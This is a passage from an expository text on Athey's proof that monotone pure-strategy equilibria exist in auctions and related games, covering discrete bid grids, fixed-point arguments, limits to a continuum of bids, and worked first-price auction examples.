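Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which comes later in the proof, also requires the set of optimal vectors to be convex. This needs proof because a whole range of types can be indifferent between bids, and there can then be more than one optimal vector. Take a first-price auction with private values and permitted bids of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and let the only rival always bid 0.2. A bidder whose value is below 0.2 prefers to lose, and bids of 0 and 0.1 both lose for certain. For values between 0.2 and 0.4 the best bid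 is 0.2, which wins half the time, and for values above 0.4 it is 0.3. The optimal vectors are therefore (x₁, 0.2, 0.4), with x₁ anywhere from 0 to 0.2, and they form a line segment, which is convex. Athey notes that one cannot rule out such indifference by assuming that each type's payoff has a single peak, or that payoffs always vary with the type.

Her Lemma 2 proves convexity in general. The difficult case is one in which two best replies differ sharply. Suppose there are three bids, low, middle and high, and both (0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8) are optimal. Their average is (0.4, 0.6), under which type 0.5 makes the middle bid. This type bids high under the first strategy and low under the second, but the middle bid is also optimal for it. Type 0.3 makes the middle bid under the first strategy, so that bid is optimal for type 0.3. Type 0.5 bids low under the second, so the low bid is optimal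 for type 0.5. By the strong set order, the larger of these two bids, the middle one, must also be optimal for the higher type, 0.5.

The general proof works the same way, starting with two optimal vectors, any weighted average of them, and a type t that bids b_m under the average. Each jump point of the average lies between the two original ones, so t bids at least b_m under one original strategy and at most b_m under one, possibly the same one. If t bids exactly b_m under either, nothing remains to prove. Otherwise t bids more than b_m under one strategy, Y, and less under the other, W. At least one of them must use b_m over some range of types, since otherwise the average would skip it too.

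- If Y uses b_m, it does so at types below t. Then b_m is best for a lower type and some smaller bid is best for t, so the larger of the two, b_m, is best for t.
- If W uses b_m, it does so at types above t. Then b_m is best for a higher type and some larger bid is best for t, so the smaller of the two, b_m, is best for t.

The convexity argument could fail under a weaker ordering of the sets that required only the highest and lowest best bids to rise with the type. The best bids could then be low and middle for types between 0.2 and 0.4, low and high between 0.4 and 0.6, and middle and high between 0.6 and 0.8. The cutoffs (0.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8) could both be optimal, but their average would assign the middle bid to types between 0.4 and 0.6, for which it is not best. An equilibrium may still exist, as Reny later showed with a proof that needs only contractible sets of best replies.

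### Continuity and the fixed point

The next step is to show that interim payoffs change continuously with the rivals' jump points. Suppose the type at which a rival's bid jumps from 0.1 to 0.2 moves from 0.70 to 0.71. Only the rival's types between those two values change their bid. With a bounded density these types have a small probability, so every other player's expected payoff changes only a little. This holds in an auction despite the payoff jumps at ties, because on a grid a small change of strategy means that a few types change their bid by a whole step, not that many types change it slightly.

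If a sequence of rivals' vectors converges to X, and a player's best replies to them converge to Y, then Y is a best reply to X. Any type that is not a jump point of Y lies strictly between two neighbouring jump points, so it makes the same bid under Y and under all but finitely many of the best replies in the sequence. That bid earns at least as much as any other permitted bid against each of the corresponding rivals' vectors. Because payoffs are continuous, it also does so against X.

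If a rule assigns to each point of a compact convex set a nonempty convex subset of that set, and limits behave in this way, then the rule has a fixed point by Kakutani's theorem. Here each point is a list of all players' jump points, and the rule assigns to each list the vectors that are optimal against it. At a fixed point, every player's vector is optimal against the others', so the list is a monotone equilibrium. If the players are in symmetric positions, applying the theorem to a single vector that they all share gives a symmetric equilibrium. Cai, Wurman and Gong (2010), in *A Note on Discrete Bid First-Price Auction with General Value Distribution*, show that first-price auctions with discrete bids have a symmetric equilibrium of this kind.

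The proof uses the SCC twice, to show that each player has a monotone best reply and that the set of optimal vectors is convex. The matching-pennies game with types on a triangle has two actions and atomless types, but it has no pure equilibrium because the SCC fails. The finite grid ensures that best bids exist and that finitely many numbers describe a strategy.

### Why the types must be atomless

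When a single type has positive probability, moving a jump point past that type changes the distribution of bids abruptly. Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon (2020), in *The importance of being discrete*, show the consequences in a first-price auction with at least three bidders. In the smallest case, three bidders have independent values, each equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Bids are whole numbers, tied bidders win nothing, and nobody uses a weakly dominated bid. In a symmetric pure equilibrium, a bidder with value 2 would have to bid 1, and a bidder with value 3 would have to bid 2. This leaves two possible bids for a bidder with value 4.

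| Everyone with value 4 bids | Payoff at value 4 from bidding 2 | Payoff at value 4 from bidding 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × (3/5)² = 0.72 | 1 × 1² = 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 × (3/5)² = 0.72 | 1 × (4/5)² = 0.64 |

In both rows a bidder with value 4 gains by switching to the other bid, so no symmetric pure equilibrium exists. The two bids would be equally good if about 24% of the bidders with value 4 bid 2 and the rest bid 3. A lottery can produce this split, and a jump point could too if the value 4 were replaced by a small interval of values.

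Asymmetric equilibria sometimes exist where symmetric ones do not. Rasooly and Gavidia-Calderon computed some for three bidders that closely resemble the usual continuous solution, but for almost every auction format they studied, they also found examples with no pure equilibrium of any kind. They proved that all-pay auctions with discrete uniform values have no symmetric pure equilibrium, however fine the grid. Filos-Ratsikas, Hollender and colleagues note in *On the Computation of Equilibria in Discrete First-Price Auctions* (2024) that mixed equilibria still exist in first-price auctions with discrete values and bids. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists in these auctions is NP-hard if values may be correlated, according to the paper on correlated priors by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues.

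Theorem 1 allows one kind of atom: the type at the bottom of the distribution may have positive probability if a range of types above it is also certain to make the player's lowest bid. No jump point can then cross the atom. For example, the theorem covers a bidder who, with probability 0.2, has no use for the object, and whose other low types also stay out of the auction.

### A second proof for first-price auctions

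With independent private values, Brouwer's simpler fixed-point theorem is enough. *On the Complexity of Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a continuous function instead of sets of best replies, so the proof needs no convexity lemma. The function adjusts every jump point. At the value where a bidder moves up from a bid b, it compares the payoff from b with the payoff from the best higher bid. If b gives the higher payoff, the jump point rises by the difference, so that more types bid b. If b gives the lower payoff, the jump point falls. Throughout, the jump points must stay in order and nobody may bid above their own value.

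By Brouwer's theorem, some list of jump points is mapped to itself, and this list is an equilibrium. To verify this, it is enough to check the values at the jump points. A bidder with value v who bids b earns (v − b)H(b), where H(b) is the chance of winning with b. This payoff is linear in v with slope H(b), which does not fall as b rises. So if b is at least as good as every lower bid at the bottom of the range of values where bidders choose it, and at least as good as every higher bid at the top, then b is best throughout the range.

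The proof establishes slightly more than Theorem 1. It allows bidders to disagree about how one another's values are distributed, and it gives an equilibrium in which no one bids above their value. Theorem 1 alone does not exclude such bids. For example, a bidder with value 0.05 loses nothing by bidding 0.1 against the rival who always bids 0.2.

Neither proof shows where the fixed point lies. Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues (2026) therefore needed a new existence argument for their algorithm in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions*. In simple cases, however, one can find the jump points by hand.

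### A worked example with two bidders

Two risk-neutral bidders compete in a first-price auction. Their private values are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. They may bid 0, h, 2h and so on up to 1/2, and a coin toss breaks ties. A bidder moves up from (k − 1)h to kh at the value xₖ, called a jump point. We look for an equilibrium in which both bidders have the same jump points. By convention, x₀ = 0 and the jump point beyond the top bid is 1.

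A bid of kh beats a rival whose value is below xₖ and ties with a rival whose value is between xₖ and xₖ₊₁. The chance of winning is therefore

xₖ + (xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)/2 = (xₖ + xₖ₊₁)/2.

At xₖ, the bidder must be indifferent between (k − 1)h and kh. Written out directly, this condition involves three jump points, but there is a shortcut. As long as the bid stays the same, a bidder's payoff rises with the value at a rate equal to the chance of winning. Between xₖ and xₖ₊₁ it therefore rises by

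(xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)(xₖ + xₖ₊₁)/2 = (xₖ₊₁² − xₖ²)/2.

Indifference means that the payoff does not jump when the bid does. A bidder with value 0 earns nothing, so adding up these increases gives a payoff of xₖ²/2 at the value xₖ. The bidder must earn exactly this by bidding kh:

(xₖ − kh)(xₖ + xₖ₊₁)/2 = xₖ²/2.

Multiplying out and cancelling xₖ² leaves xₖxₖ₊₁ = kh(xₖ + xₖ₊₁), or

1/xₖ + 1/xₖ₊₁ = 1/(kh).

We can now solve for the jump points, starting with the highest bid. For this bid, kh = 1/2 and xₖ₊₁ = 1, so 1/xₖ = 2 − 1 and xₖ = 1. Only a bidder with a value of exactly 1, which has probability zero, might bid 1/2. With h = 1/4, the remaining jump point satisfies 1/x₁ = 4 − 1 = 3. Bidders with values below 1/3 bid 0, and all others bid 1/4.

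When h = 1/8, we get 1/x₃ = 8/3 − 1 = 5/3, 1/x₂ = 4 − 5/3 = 7/3 and 1/x₁ = 8 − 7/3 = 17/3, so the jump points are 3/17, 3/7, 3/5 and 1.

| Value | Bid when h = 1/8 | Chance of winning | Half the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3/17 | 0 | 0.088 | 0 to 0.088 |
| 3/17 to 3/7 | 0.125 | 0.303 | 0.088 to 0.214 |
| 3/7 to 3/5 | 0.25 | 0.514 | 0.214 to 0.3 |
| 3/5 to 1 | 0.375 | 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

At the value 3/5, for example, bids of 0.25 and 0.375 both earn 0.18 (0.35 × 0.514 and 0.225 × 0.8). Comparing neighbouring bids is enough because the payoff lines get steeper as the bid rises. A bidder whose value exceeds 3/5 prefers 0.375 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.125, and 0.125 to 0.

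The last column contains the bids in the continuum equilibrium. For any h, the grid bid differs from half the value by less than one step, because xₖ is greater than 2(k − 1)h and at most 2kh. The top jump point satisfies these bounds, and if xₖ₊₁ does, the equation above implies that xₖ does too.

Bidders' payoffs are also close to those in the continuum equilibrium, where a bidder with value v wins with probability v and earns v²/2. On the grid the bidder earns the same at each jump point and slightly more in between, where the payoff follows a straight line instead of the curve. The seller's expected revenue is lower on the grid, at about 0.303 for h = 1/8 and 0.222 for h = 1/4, compared with 1/3 in the continuum. Ties have probability zero in the continuum equilibrium but occur 28% of the time for h = 1/8 and 56% of the time for h = 1/4. None of this affects the existence proof on a grid,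 but ties become the main problem when the grid gets finer.

With n bidders and uniform values, the same reasoning gives a payoff of xₖⁿ/n at each jump point. A bidder with value 1 therefore earns 1/n whatever the grid, a fact that Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues connect with the method by which Chwe described these equilibria in 1989. The jump points themselves soon become less tidy. In an example from the 2021 paper by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, three bidders may bid only 0 or 1/2. If x is the jump point, a bid of 0 wins with probability x²/3 and a bid of 1/2 with probability (1 + x + x²)/3. Indifference at x requires

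x · x² = (x − 1/2)(1 + x + x²),

which simplifies to x² + x − 1 = 0. The solution is (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. Even with the simplest inputs, then, the equilibrium can be an irrational number, which a computer that works with fractions can only approximate.

### Strategies that rise and fall

Athey asked in a 1997 working paper whether the method extends to strategies that are not monotone. She measured a strategy's complexity by how often it changes direction, from nondecreasing to nonincreasing or back. A pure equilibrium exists if the number of changes can be bounded for each player so that, whenever all rivals stay within their bounds, the player's best reply is within that player's bound. The SCC is the special case in which no strategy changes direction.

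The argument can fail because the set of optimal strategies is no longer guaranteed to be convex. Suppose a player chooses between a low and a high action, and types between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8 are indifferent, while all others strictly prefer the low action. It is then optimal to take the high action only between 0.2 and 0.4, or only between 0.6 and 0.8. Averaging the endpoints of these intervals gives a strategy that takes the high action between 0.4 and 0.6, where the player strictly prefers the low one. Athey's extension excludes such cases by assuming that almost every type has a unique best action. This assumption is strong in an auction because all bids that are certain to lose earn the same payoff.

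Matching pennies fails even this more general test. Player 1's best reply roughly mirrors player 2's strategy, while player 2's best reply reverses player 1's. Athey concludes that no bounds on complexity can hold for both players at once.

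## From finite grids to a continuum of bids

Auction models usually let a bid be any number in an interval, because first-order conditions require a continuum of bids. To find an equilibrium, Athey solves the auction on finer and finer grids of bids and takes a limit. The strategies on successive grids have to converge, which monotonicity guarantees. The limit also has to be an equilibrium. This is easy to show when payoffs are continuous, but for auctions it is the hardest part of the proof.

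### Why monotone strategies converge

By Helly's selection theorem, every sequence of nondecreasing functions with values between fixed bounds has a subsequence that converges at every point to a nondecreasing function. Here the functions are one player's equilibrium strategies on successive grids.

The proof starts with the rational types, which we can put in a list. The bids of the first type form a bounded sequence, so they converge along some subsequence of the strategies. From that subsequence we pick a further one along which the bids of the second type converge too, and we continue this way down the list. We then take the first strategy from the first subsequence, the second from the second, and so on. The resulting sequence converges at every rational type.

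Convergence at the rational types extends to the other types because the strategies are monotone. The bid of any type t lies between the bids of the rational types below it and those above it. If the limiting bids of these rational types approach the same number as the types approach t from either side, the bids of t converge to that number. Otherwise, the limiting strategy jumps at t. A monotone function has at most countably many jumps, so we can pick a further subsequence along which the bids converge at those types too. With several players, we repeat the procedure for each player in turn.

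Without monotonicity, a sequence of strategies may have no convergent subsequence. Let the nth strategy divide the types from 0 to 1 into 2ⁿ equal intervals and bid 0 and 1 on alternate intervals. Any two of these strategies disagree for exactly half of all types, so no subsequence converges. The same infinitely fast switching made a pure equilibrium impossible in the matching-pennies game. Monotone strategies cannot switch back and forth. In the worked example with two bidders and uniform values, the staircases stay within one step of half the value, so they converge to it as the steps shrink.

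### The limit when payoffs are continuous

Theorem 2 in Athey covers games in which each player chooses an action from a closed interval and payoffs are continuous in all players' actions. If such a game has a monotone equilibrium whenever the players are restricted to finitely many actions, it also has one when they can choose any action in their intervals.

For the proof, divide each interval into 10ⁿ equal steps, and let sⁿ be a monotone equilibrium on this grid. By Helly's theorem, some subsequence converges to monotone strategies s. Now take a type t of player i. On the grids it takes actions bⁿ, which converge to b = sᵢ(t). Let a be any other action in the interval, and pick grid actions aⁿ that converge to a. Because sⁿ is an equilibrium,

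Uᵢ(bⁿ, t; sⁿ₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(aⁿ, t; sⁿ₋ᵢ),

where sⁿ₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies. Both sides are averages over the other players' types. For each list of those types, all the actions converge, so by continuity the payoff converges too. If payoffs are bounded, the averages also converge, and in the limit

Uᵢ(b, t; s₋ᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(a, t; s₋ᵢ).

So b is a best reply for t. On each grid the original inequality may fail at the jump points, but there are only countably many of these across all the grids, and together they have probability zero.

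The proof uses the SCC only through Theorem 1, which supplies the equilibria on the grids. Together, the two theorems give the existence result for continuous payoffs already applied to price competition. Athey points out that Khan and Sun's examples of games with continuous payoffs but no pure equilibrium violate the SCC. The limit argument needs somewhat less than monotonicity, and Athey's 1997 working paper extends it to strategies of bounded variation, whose ups and downs add up to a finite total.

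### Ties that appear only in the limit

In an auction, the last step of this proof can fail. Suppose that on a grid with step h, some of bidder 1's types, with total probability 0.3, bid 0.40. Bidder 2 has value 0.70 and bids 0.40 + h. On every grid, bidder 2 beats all of these types and earns 0.3 × (0.30 − h) against them, which approaches 0.09 as h shrinks. In the limit both bid 0.40 and a coin toss decides the winner, so bidder 2 earns only 0.045 against them. The inequalities on the grids compare other bids with one that earns close to 0.09 against these types, so they do not show that 0.40 is a best reply in the limit, where it earns 0.045 less.

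The two bids differ on each finite grid but are equal in the limit. An existence proof therefore has to show that the limiting strategies do not create ties of this kind.

### Athey's auction model

Athey writes a player's payoff in a form that covers several auction formats. Let Wᵢ(bᵢ, t) be what player i gets from winning with the bid bᵢ when the list of all players' types is t, and let Lᵢ(bᵢ, t) be what the player gets from losing. If pᵢ(b) is the chance of winning given the list b of all bids, the payoff is

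uᵢ(b, t) = Lᵢ(bᵢ, t) + pᵢ(b) Gᵢ(bᵢ, t), where Gᵢ = Wᵢ − Lᵢ.

A player who loses gets L, and a player who wins gets L plus G. In a first-price auction with risk-neutral bidders, L is zero and G is the object's value minus the bid. In an all-pay auction, L is minus the bid and G is the object's value. With k identical units and bidders who want one each, a player wins if fewer than k others bid at least as much, loses if k or more others bid more, and otherwise enters a lottery. Each player may also stay out, an action called Q that ranks below every permitted bid.

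W and L depend on the player's own bid, and the other players' bids affect only the chance of winning. The model therefore excludes second-price and uniform-price auctions, in which the winner's payment depends on what others bid.

Theorem 6 rests on the SCC and three assumptions.

- **A1.** The types have a bounded joint density, and expected payoffs are finite when the others use monotone strategies. Theorem 1 already needed this.
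- **A2.** The range of possible types for one player does not depend on the others' types. W and L are bounded and continuous. Staying out brings 0, losing never brings more than 0, and the highest permitted bid is too high for anyone to want to make it. G falls as the bid rises and increases with the player's own type, at no less than some fixed rate λ: if the type rises by ε, then G rises by at least λε.
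- **A3.** Suppose that all other players use monotone strategies. Then E[Gᵢ(bᵢ, t) | tᵢ, i wins with b′], the expected gain from winning given that a bid of b′ would win, strictly increases with tᵢ and does not fall as b′ rises.

The first part of A2 ensures that if one player makes some bid with positive probability, every type of every other player expects to meet that bid with positive probability. Types distributed on a triangle, as in the matching-pennies example, violate this condition. Read literally, A2 also excludes all-pay auctions with risk-neutral bidders, because G does not fall as the bid rises in those auctions. Athey still applies the theorem to them, and the argument below does not require G to fall.

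Under A3, the wins a bidder adds by bidding higher are always at least as good, for a given payment, as the wins the bidder already has. This holds automatically with private values, because the others' types then don't affect the object's value. For an example with interdependent values, suppose the object is worth the average of two bidders' types, and the rival, whose type is uniform on [0, 1], bids half that type. If a bidder with type 0.6 wins with a bid of 0.2, the rival's type is below 0.4, so the object is worth 0.40 on average. If the bidder wins with 0.3, the rival's type is below 0.6, so the average is 0.45. The higher bid adds wins against types between 0.4 and 0.6, and in those wins the object is worth 0.55 on average. Athey calls the assumption standard but fairly restrictive. Milgrom and Weber proved it for first-price auctions with affiliated types in which G strictly increases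 with the bidder's own type and never falls as others' types rise.

### Why two bidders cannot share a mass point

Suppose that under the limiting strategies, two bidders each bid 0.40 with probability 0.3. A bidder with value 0.70 who moves from 0.40 to 0.41 wins all the ties instead of half of them. This raises the chance of winning by 0.15, for an expected gain of 0.15 × 0.29 = 0.0435. The bidder also pays 0.01 more when 0.40 would have won anyway, which costs at most 0.01 in expectation. The bidder therefore gains by moving up, so the limit is not an equilibrium.

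But this does not yet give a contradiction, because we have not shown that the limit is an equilibrium. The strategies on the grids are equilibria, but the two bidders need not tie there. We therefore have to find a profitable deviation on some fine grid.

Let each bidder's group be the types that bid 0.40 in the limit. On a fine enough grid, nearly all of them bid strictly between 0.39 and 0.41. By monotonicity, if one type near the bottom of a group and one near the top both bid in this range, so does every type in between. Suppose for now that everyone in the two groups has a value of at least 0.70, and consider the lowest bid that any of them makes. A type that makes this bid can at best tie with the whole other group, so it beats that group with a probability of at most 0.15. A bid of 0.41 would beat the whole group. The extra chance of winning is worth at least 0.15 × 0.29 = 0.0435,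 while the extra payment is less than 0.02. The type would therefore deviate, which contradicts the equilibrium on the grid.

Athey's Lemma 5 proves this in general by ruling out the bids in the narrow range one by one, starting from the lowest. The lowest types in a group may gain almost nothing from winning, so Athey sets aside a small slice of them, of width κ. By A2, all the other types in the group gain at least about λκ from winning. Athey then chooses a range of bids so narrow that the extra payment is small compared with this gain, and then a grid fine enough for the groups to bid within that range. With interdependent values, A3 ensures that the additional wins are worth having.

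If there are other bidders, beating the tied rival wins the object only when the others bid less. For example, if a third bidder always bids more in a single-object auction, ties between the two lower bidders do not affect anyone's payoff.

### Bids that never win

The deviation is profitable only if the bidder wants to win. A bidder can stay out for free, but a bid that never wins also costs nothing, so a bidder may make one even if winning at that price would be a loss.

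Suppose that in a first-price auction, bidder 1's value is between 0.2 and 0.3 and bidder 2's is between 0.9 and 1. On a grid with step h, it is an equilibrium for bidder 1 always to bid 0.4 − h and for bidder 2 always to bid 0.4. Bidder 2 wins every time and would tie or lose with a lower bid. Bidder 1 never wins, so bidding above its value costs it nothing. As h shrinks, both bids converge to 0.4. In the limit they tie, so bidder 1 wins half the time and loses at least 0.1 on each win. Bidder 1 would lose even more by outbidding bidder 2, because it would then win every time.

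Athey's Lemma 4 avoids such equilibria by modifying the game slightly so that each player's types within δ of the lowest must stay out. All rivals then stay out with positive probability, so every bid sometimes wins. In the example, a bid of 0.39 would now sometimes win at a loss, and bidder 1 would bid less than the object's value. In general, a type that bids must expect at least as much from bidding as from staying out. Losing never brings more than zero, so the expected gain from winning cannot be negative.

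Forcing the lowest types to choose the lowest action leaves the strategies monotone, so the SCC and the fixed-point argument of Theorem 1 still apply. As δ goes to zero on a fixed grid, a subsequence of the equilibria converges to an equilibrium of the original grid game. In this equilibrium, a type that makes a bid would not regret winning with it, in the sense that the expected gain from winning in the modified games has a nonnegative limit. Theorem 6 uses only grid equilibria obtained this way.

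### A mass point of one bidder

Lemma 5 allows a single bidder to have a mass point. Suppose that bidder 1 bids 0.40 with probability 0.3 and that bidder 2's bids rise smoothly through 0.40. Only one type of bidder 2 bids exactly 0.40 and faces a tie, and that type has probability zero. A monotone strategy has at most countably many mass points, so together they affect a set of rival types with probability zero. An equilibrium requires optimal bids only from almost every type. Athey notes that a longer argument can also exclude these mass points, but that the existence of an equilibrium does not depend on it.

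One also has to check deviations *to* a bid at which a rival has a mass point. At most one rival can have a mass point there, so with a fair coin toss the payoff from that bid is halfway between the payoffs from bidding just below and just above it, as in the table of payoffs around 0.40 at the beginning. One of the two neighbouring bids is at least as good, and there are bids arbitrarily close by at which no rival has a mass point. If none of those bids is a profitable deviation, the tied bid is not one either.

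For almost every type, the interim payoff is therefore continuous at the limiting bid, and the proof of Theorem 2 still applies. It follows that an auction of this form that satisfies A1 to A3 and the SCC has a monotone equilibrium when bids can be any number in an interval (Theorem 6). The theorem allows bidders to differ in their attitudes to risk, type distributions and reserve prices.

Earlier proofs for first-price auctions either solved the differential equations that equilibrium bids must satisfy, as Lebrun and Bajari did, or took limits of auctions with finitely many types or bids, as Maskin and Riley did. Athey's proof takes the second approach, but frames existence in terms of the single-crossing condition. Once existence is proved, standard arguments give the properties needed for calculus, such as strictly increasing bids in the interior of the range that bidders use.

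Theorem 6 still requires the SCC to hold on the grids, where ties can make it fail. Reny and Zamir (2004) avoid this problem in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Monotone Equilibria in Asymmetric First-Price Auctions* by using grids on which no two bidders can make the same serious bid.

### An equilibrium that disappears in the limit

Athey cites a model of research contests by Fullerton and McAfee to show that the limit can fail. In the model, a sponsor offers a prize for the best innovation and auctions the right to compete for it. In *Auctioning Capacity*, McAfee (1998) reduces the problem to a game about birthdays. The two highest bidders enter a tournament, and each pays the third-highest bid. The entrant whose birthday falls later in the year wins $10.

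Consider three bidders whose birthdays we treat as independent types, uniform on [0, 1]. Suppose first that bids can be any amount and all three use the same monotone strategy. A small change in a positive bid matters only if it decides whether the bidder or a rival with almost the same bid gets the last place. The other entrant then almost certainly has a later birthday, so the bidder would pay to enter and lose. The bidder would do better by bidding a little less. If several types make the same positive bid, the lowest of them has the same reason to bid less.

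The only remaining possibility is that everyone bids zero. A bidder of type t then enters with probability 2/3 and, if they enter, wins with probability t, so their expected payoff is 6.67t dollars. If they bid one cent instead, they are sure to enter, the price is still zero, and their expected payoff rises to 10t dollars. So there is no symmetric monotone equilibrium.

When bids are restricted to a finite grid, the game has a pure-strategy equilibrium. An entrant pays the lower of the two rivals' bids, whatever the entrant's own bid, so bidding higher only makes entry more likely. Entry is worth more to someone with a later birthday, so the SCC holds and Theorem 1 applies.

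To find the equilibrium, let bₖ = kh be the permitted bids, pₖ the share of types that bid exactly bₖ, and Rₖ the share that bid bₖ or more. The type that moves up from bₖ₋₁ to bₖ must be indifferent between them:

(1/3)(10 − bₖ₋₁)pₖ₋₁² = bₖ₋₁pₖ₋₁Rₖ + (2/3)bₖpₖ² + bₖpₖRₖ₊₁.

The left side is the gain from certain entry when both rivals bid bₖ₋₁ and have earlier birthdays. The right side is the loss from entering more often against a rival with a later birthday. Solving these equations downwards from the top bid of $10 gives the following averages.

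| Permitted bids | Average bid |
|---|---|
| Whole dollars | $1.47 |
| Multiples of 10 cents | $0.49 |
| Whole cents | $0.16 |

With whole-dollar bids, about 25% of types bid nothing, 32% bid $1, 24% bid $2, and the rest bid more. As the step h shrinks, bids fall roughly in proportion to the square root of h. On a one-cent grid, a bidder with a late birthday still outbids most others by a few cents. In the limit all bids are zero, so they no longer rank the bidders, and a lottery decides who enters.

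The example does not fit Theorem 6, because an entrant's payment depends on others' bids. The reasoning behind A3 also fails, because a higher bid lets a bidder enter against stronger opponents, so the wins it adds are worse than those a lower bid would already secure.

Fullerton and McAfee (1996), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, derive the result for any number of firms. In their simplest version, each firm already has an innovation and can do no more research. The m highest bidders enter and pay the highest losing bid. If a firm with innovation x bids as though it had innovation r, its expected profit is

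P ∫₀^min(r, x) [(F(x) − F(y))/(1 − F(y))]^(m−1) g(y) dy − ∫₀^r B(y) g(y) dy.

Here P is the prize, F is the distribution of innovations, B is the bidding strategy, y is the innovation of the best firm left out, and g is the density of y. The expression in square brackets is the chance that one other entrant has a worse innovation than x. At r = x the marginal case is y = x, where this chance is zero, so the first-order condition reduces to B(x) = 0 for every x.

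Allowing further research after entry does not solve the problem. If research costs c per unit of effort, no entrant does more research once the best existing innovation is better than a share e^(−c/P) of the distribution, which is about 90% when c = 1 and P = 10. Firms with innovations above that level are in the same position as before and would again have to bid zero. Making entrants pay their own bids does not produce a symmetric equilibrium either.

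The failure concerns symmetric equilibria. The birthday game with a continuum of bids has an equilibrium in which two bidders always bid $10 and the third always bids zero. The third bidder could enter only by paying $10 for a chance to win $10. This equilibrium is monotone because constant strategies are monotone, but the bids do not depend on the birthdays, and it seems an unlikely prediction for three bidders in identical positions.

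Fullerton and McAfee fix this by making every bidder pay, whether or not they enter, and giving each entrant a fixed payment K as well as a chance at the prize. A slightly higher bid then improves a firm's chance of receiving K, even if the firm expects to be the weakest entrant, and a strictly increasing equilibrium exists. McAfee remarks that auctions in which the losers pay have undesirable political properties.

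### Small bid increments in real auctions

Real bids come in cents or larger units, so one could also conclude from such examples that the continuum is the wrong model. Haller and Lengwiler (1998), in *A Discrete Model of Discriminatory Price Auctions*, take this view of a result by Menezes and Monteiro, who found that a pay-your-bid auction for several units has no pure equilibrium except under special conditions on demand. Menezes and Monteiro suspected a problem with the auction format. Haller and Lengwiler observe that a pure equilibrium does exist when bids must be multiples of a smallest unit, and suggest that the problem is in the modelling.

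Where Theorem 6 applies, the choice matters much less. Athey concludes that the continuum is an appropriate abstraction for auctions with small increments, and that small changes in the increments will have little effect on revenue or on who wins. *Testing Equilibrium Behaviour At First-Price, Sealed-Bid Auctions With Discrete Bid Increments* reaches a similar conclusion for first-price auctions with independent private values, where the differences from continuous bidding typically vanish as the increments go to zero. In the earlier example with two bidders and uniform values, the seller's revenue loss on the grid shrinks roughly with the square of the step and is about 0.0002 with steps of 0.01.

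The theorem does not establish how fine a grid must be for a good approximation. It also guarantees convergence only along a subsequence of grids, and only for equilibria chosen as in Lemma 4. If the continuum auction has several equilibria, different subsequences may converge to different equilibria, and some equilibria may not be limits of grid equilibria. If it has only one monotone equilibrium, every convergent subsequence must converge to it, so the whole sequence does too.

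The all-pay auctions with discrete values have no symmetric pure equilibrium, however fine the grid. This is consistent with the theorem, because A1 rules out value distributions with atoms.

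## Which auction formats satisfy the condition

Athey's Theorem 7 lists three auctions and two pricing games that satisfy the SCC, along with the assumptions each one needs. In all five, players may differ and may face different reserve prices. The theorem also establishes A3, the assumption that the extra wins a player gets by bidding higher are at least as good as the existing ones. Together with A1 and A2, this gives a monotone equilibrium whether bids lie on a grid or a continuum.

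The assumptions about values and types come in four versions:

- Affiliated private values: each bidder's value is their own type, and types are affiliated. Independent private values are a special case.
- Interdependent values with independent types: a bidder's value rises with everyone's types. It could be a weighted average of them, for example.
- A common value with conditionally independent types: each type is the object's unknown value plus an independent error.
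- General affiliated values: a bidder's value rises with everyone's types, and types are affiliated.

Attitudes to risk also matter. Let V(x) be a bidder's utility from gaining x, with V(0) = 0. A bidder is risk-averse if V is concave. Athey calls a bidder "not too risk-loving" if the logarithm of V is concave, which is a weaker requirement than risk aversion.

| Format | Values and types | Risk attitude | Result |
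|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Affiliated private values | Not too risk-loving | SCC holds |
| First-price | Common value, conditionally independent types | Neutral or averse | SCC holds |
| First-price | Interdependent values, independent types | Neutral | SCC holds |
| First-price | General affiliated values, two bidders | Neutral or averse | SCC holds |
| Pay-your-bid, one unit per bidder | Independent private values | Not too risk-loving | SCC holds |
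| All-pay | Independent private values | Neutral or averse | SCC holds |
| All-pay | Interdependent values, independent types | Neutral | SCC holds |
| All-pay | Affiliated types | Neutral | SCC can fail |
| Bertrand pricing | As for first-price auctions | Neutral | SCC holds |
| Price dispersion | Independent types | Neutral | SCC holds |
| Second-price | Private values | Any | Monotone equilibrium, even where the SCC fails |
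| Second-price | Interdependent values, three unlike bidders | Neutral | Possibly no undominated monotone equilibrium |
| Double auction | Dependent types | Neutral | SCC can fail, but large symmetric markets have monotone equilibria with trade |

The gap in the table is the first-price auction with general affiliated values and three or more asymmetric bidders. The SCC can fail in this case, but Reny and Zamir's proof that an equilibrium exists does not require it to hold.

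### Independent types

If types are independent, values are private and bidders are risk-neutral, the earlier argument for two bids in a first-price auction extends to every auction in the table. Let H(b) be the chance of winning with a bid of b, and M(b) the expected payment. Neither depends on the bidder's own type t, so the interim payoff is

tH(b) − M(b),

and the gain from raising the bid from b to b′ is

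t[H(b′) − H(b)] − [M(b′) − M(b)].

A higher bid never lowers the chance of winning, so this gain never falls as t rises. The formats differ only in M, which is bH(b) in a first-price auction and b in an all-pay auction. In a second-price auction, M is the average of the highest rival bid, with that bid counted as zero unless it is below b.

The argument extends to interdependent values if a bidder's value is a weighted average of all types. With weight w on the bidder's own type, the payoff rises with t at the rate wH(b), which again increases with the bid.

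Risk attitudes change the calculation. In a first-price auction the payoff becomes

V(t − b)H(b).

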